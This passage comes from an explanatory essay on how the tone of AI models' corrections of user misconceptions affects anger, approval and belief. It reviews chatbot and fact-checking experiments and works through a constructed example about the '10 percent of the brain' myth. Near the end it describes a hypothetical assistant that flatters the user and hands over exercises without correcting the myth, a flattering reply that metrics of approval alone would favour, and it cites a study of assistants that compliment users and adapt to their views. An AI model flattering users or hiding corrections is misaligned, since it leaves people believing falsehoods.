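One way to reconcile these findings is that advice limits people's choices in a way that factual corrections don't. People think they are free to decide whether to buy a television, so an order not to buy one threatens that freedom, and polite wording makes clear that the decision is still theirs. Learning that no part of the brain sits idle doesn't restrict what a user can do.

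A factual correction can also persuade people with its evidence, and that evidence is the same whether the corrector is pleasant or rude. The direct chatbot's messages contained little besides an instruction, so people had not much to judge except its manner.

The experiments also disagree less if we compare the same outcomes. In both the chatbot and headline experiments, people viewed the message more favorably when its wording was gentler. Their results on persuasion differ, but Cox and colleagues asked people how persuasive a message was, while Martel and colleagues asked whether they had changed their view of a headline. Someone can call a correction unconvincing because they dislike it and still stop believing the claim.

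Facts and advice can overlap. Telling someone that raw milk is no more nutritious than pasteurised milk and can carry harmful bacteria comes close to telling them not to drink it. People may also be as protective of their political opinions as they are of their choices.

The subject of the choice also seemed to matter. The direct chatbot was less persuasive about public-spirited behaviour, such as voting or saving water, than about participants' own diet, sleep or money (2.39 versus 2.84). One participant said "it had no place in pushing me to vote or not". A correction about an election could provoke the same reaction if the user takes it as a hint about how to vote.

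The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments differed in too many other ways, including whether the corrector was a chatbot or a stranger. A better experiment would have one chatbot correct both a belief (that salt has no effect on blood pressure) and a plan (to eat a very salty meal), using the same tones and the same amount of evidence for each. If the explanation is right, bluntness should cause much more anger when the chatbot corrects the plan than when it corrects the belief.

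### Whether sounding human helps

Wording also affects how human an assistant seems, and older studies found conflicting results on whether seeming more human raises or lowers reactance. Cox and colleagues summarise two of them. Ghazali and colleagues, who studied dietary advice, found that commands provoked more reactance as plain text than from a robot with non-verbal cues. Roubroeks and colleagues, who studied advice about sustainability, found that machines provoked more reactance when they seemed more like social beings, particularly if they used controlling language. Both results are plausible, since a friendly manner can soften a command, but a command may also feel more controlling when it seems to come from somebody.

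Those studies predate assistants built on large language models, which can sound human in text alone. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with such an assistant. It either complimented them or used a neutral tone, and either moved towards their opinion or kept giving a balanced view.

People felt less reactance with the assistant that adapted to their opinion than with the one that kept its balanced view, which suggests that even mild disagreement can irritate people. Compliments made the assistant seem more like a social presence, which increased trust. Adapting to users' opinions without complimenting them also increased trust, but when the assistant did both, users found it less authentic and trusted it less.

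Cox and colleagues' results are another reason not to rely on making a chatbot seem human. Participants often described the hesitant chatbot as human-like, and one compared it to a "sarcastic friend", but it made people about as angry as the direct one did. Its slips contained digs at the user's choices, though, so the human-like manner may not have been what annoyed them.

Ballot and colleagues found that people felt slightly less threatened when they believed the corrector was human. But an assistant can't honestly claim to be human, and the newer experiments give little reason to think that just sounding human would have the same effect.

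### Giving the other side a hearing

A corrector can soften a refutation by taking the user's reasons seriously. A two-sided refutation does this by presenting the opposing argument before the evidence against it. *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger* (Ellwood, 2021) reports Jieyu Ding Featherstone and Jingwen Zhang's experiment on such refutations.

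In a 2018 experiment, 609 people each read one of five texts. One claimed that the government and drug companies had covered up the truth about the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and another claimed that scientists disagreed about its safety. Two others presented those arguments and refuted them, and the last had nothing to do with vaccines. People who read a refutation reported less anger than people who read the misinformation, and had more positive attitudes to vaccines. The difference in anger statistically accounted for some of the difference in attitudes.

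The experiment can't show whether hearing both sides calms people down, because no group read a one-sided correction. A story about officials hiding the dangers of a vaccine will anger anyone who believes it, and evidence that the story is false should make them less angry, however many sides it presents. The participants also hadn't made the claims themselves, and nothing in Ellwood's account suggests that they were angry at a corrector. The experiment is some evidence that a refutation can repeat the false argument without doing harm, since attitudes to vaccines were no worse after the refutations than after the unrelated text.

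*The effects of positive and negative emotional text content on knowledge revision* (2020) reports three experiments with texts that identified, refuted and explained misconceptions about vaccines. Adding negative emotional content helped readers revise what they knew, while adding positive content made the refutation less effective. This suggests that adding pleasant material to a correction can weaken it. But emotional content about vaccines is different from courtesy to the reader, so the finding doesn't justify rudeness.

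### A constructed example

Suppose again that a user asks for exercises to wake up the idle 90 percent of their brain. These invented answers all correct the myth:

- **A bare flag:** "The claim that 90 percent of the brain is idle is false."
- **A blunt refutation:** "That's wrong, and you should stop repeating it. Brain scans show activity throughout the brain, even during sleep."
- **A refutation that concedes a point:** "You're right that practice can improve many mental skills. But no part of the brain is idle. Scans show activity throughout it, even during sleep. Would you like some exercises for a particular skill, such as remembering names?"

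The evidence suggests roughly these reactions, although nobody has tested these answers:

| Answer | Anger at the assistant | Approval | Belief in the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | Low, with some irritation at getting no reason | Fairly low, because it doesn't help | Falls a little |
| Blunt refutation | Highest of the three, but still low for most users | Low | Falls more |
| Refutation that concedes a point | Lowest | Highest of the three | Falls about as much as after the blunt refutation |

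The prediction about belief has the strongest support. Chuai and colleagues cite several experiments in which telling people that a claim was false reduced their belief in it, especially when they were also told why. Costello and colleagues' debunking conversations lost most of their effect when the AI couldn't use evidence. The two refutations contain the same evidence, so their effects on belief should be similar.

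Most of the extra anger at the blunt answer should come from "you should stop repeating it", because those words tell the user what to do. An assistant could drop them without losing any evidence. The reaction to the bare flag is harder to predict because the flag, like the direct chatbot, gives no reasons, but it doesn't tell the user what to do. In all three cases the anger should be slight, since the user has little at stake and nobody is watching.

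Of the corrections, the conceding answer should earn the most approval because it is more polite and still helps with what the user wanted. It also makes the assistant's good intentions clearer, and John and colleagues found that people dislike the bearer of bad news less when they know that person means well. It might still get lower ratings than an answer that supplies the exercises without mentioning the myth.

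### Softening that hides the correction

Now suppose the assistant answers, "What a fascinating question! Some researchers see it a little differently, but here are five exercises to unlock more of your brain." This answer would probably cause the least anger and might well get the highest rating, but the user would still believe the myth. A developer who tracked only anger and approval would therefore choose it over the answers that correct the myth.

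It is a mistake to state a fact with the kind of politeness that suits advice. "Have you considered a salad?" leaves the decision to the user, as advice should, but "Have you considered that the whole brain might be active?" makes a settled fact sound like one of several options. The assistant can state the fact plainly and still let the user choose what to do next, such as whether to try memory exercises.

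Hedging carries a similar risk. The hedged comments in Martel and colleagues' experiment still said that Snopes had found the headline false, so their results don't show that people would accept a hedge on its own. An assistant that knows the brain claim is false also misleads the user if it says the claim "might not be true".

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that a confident tone in AI explanations did not change people's agreement or trust, but reduced their odds of spotting an error by about 39 percent. An assistant therefore seems to gain nothing by sounding more certain than the evidence allows, even when it is right, and users are less likely to notice its errors.

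If the assistant endorsed the myth earlier in the conversation, it should admit the mistake and make the correction itself. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared corrections of a chatbot's error by the chatbot, an expert and a webpage. Belief in the error fell by similar amounts in all three cases, but the chatbot kept more of its credibility when it made the correction.

An overly generous concession can also hide the correction. If the assistant says "You're right that we all have untapped potential," a user who believes we use only 10 percent of our brains will probably take it as agreement. Even an accurate concession can mislead someone who reads only the first sentence, so the assistant may do better to put the correction first. Missing the correction is more dangerous when the claim is about raw milk, which could make the user seriously ill, than when it is about the brain.
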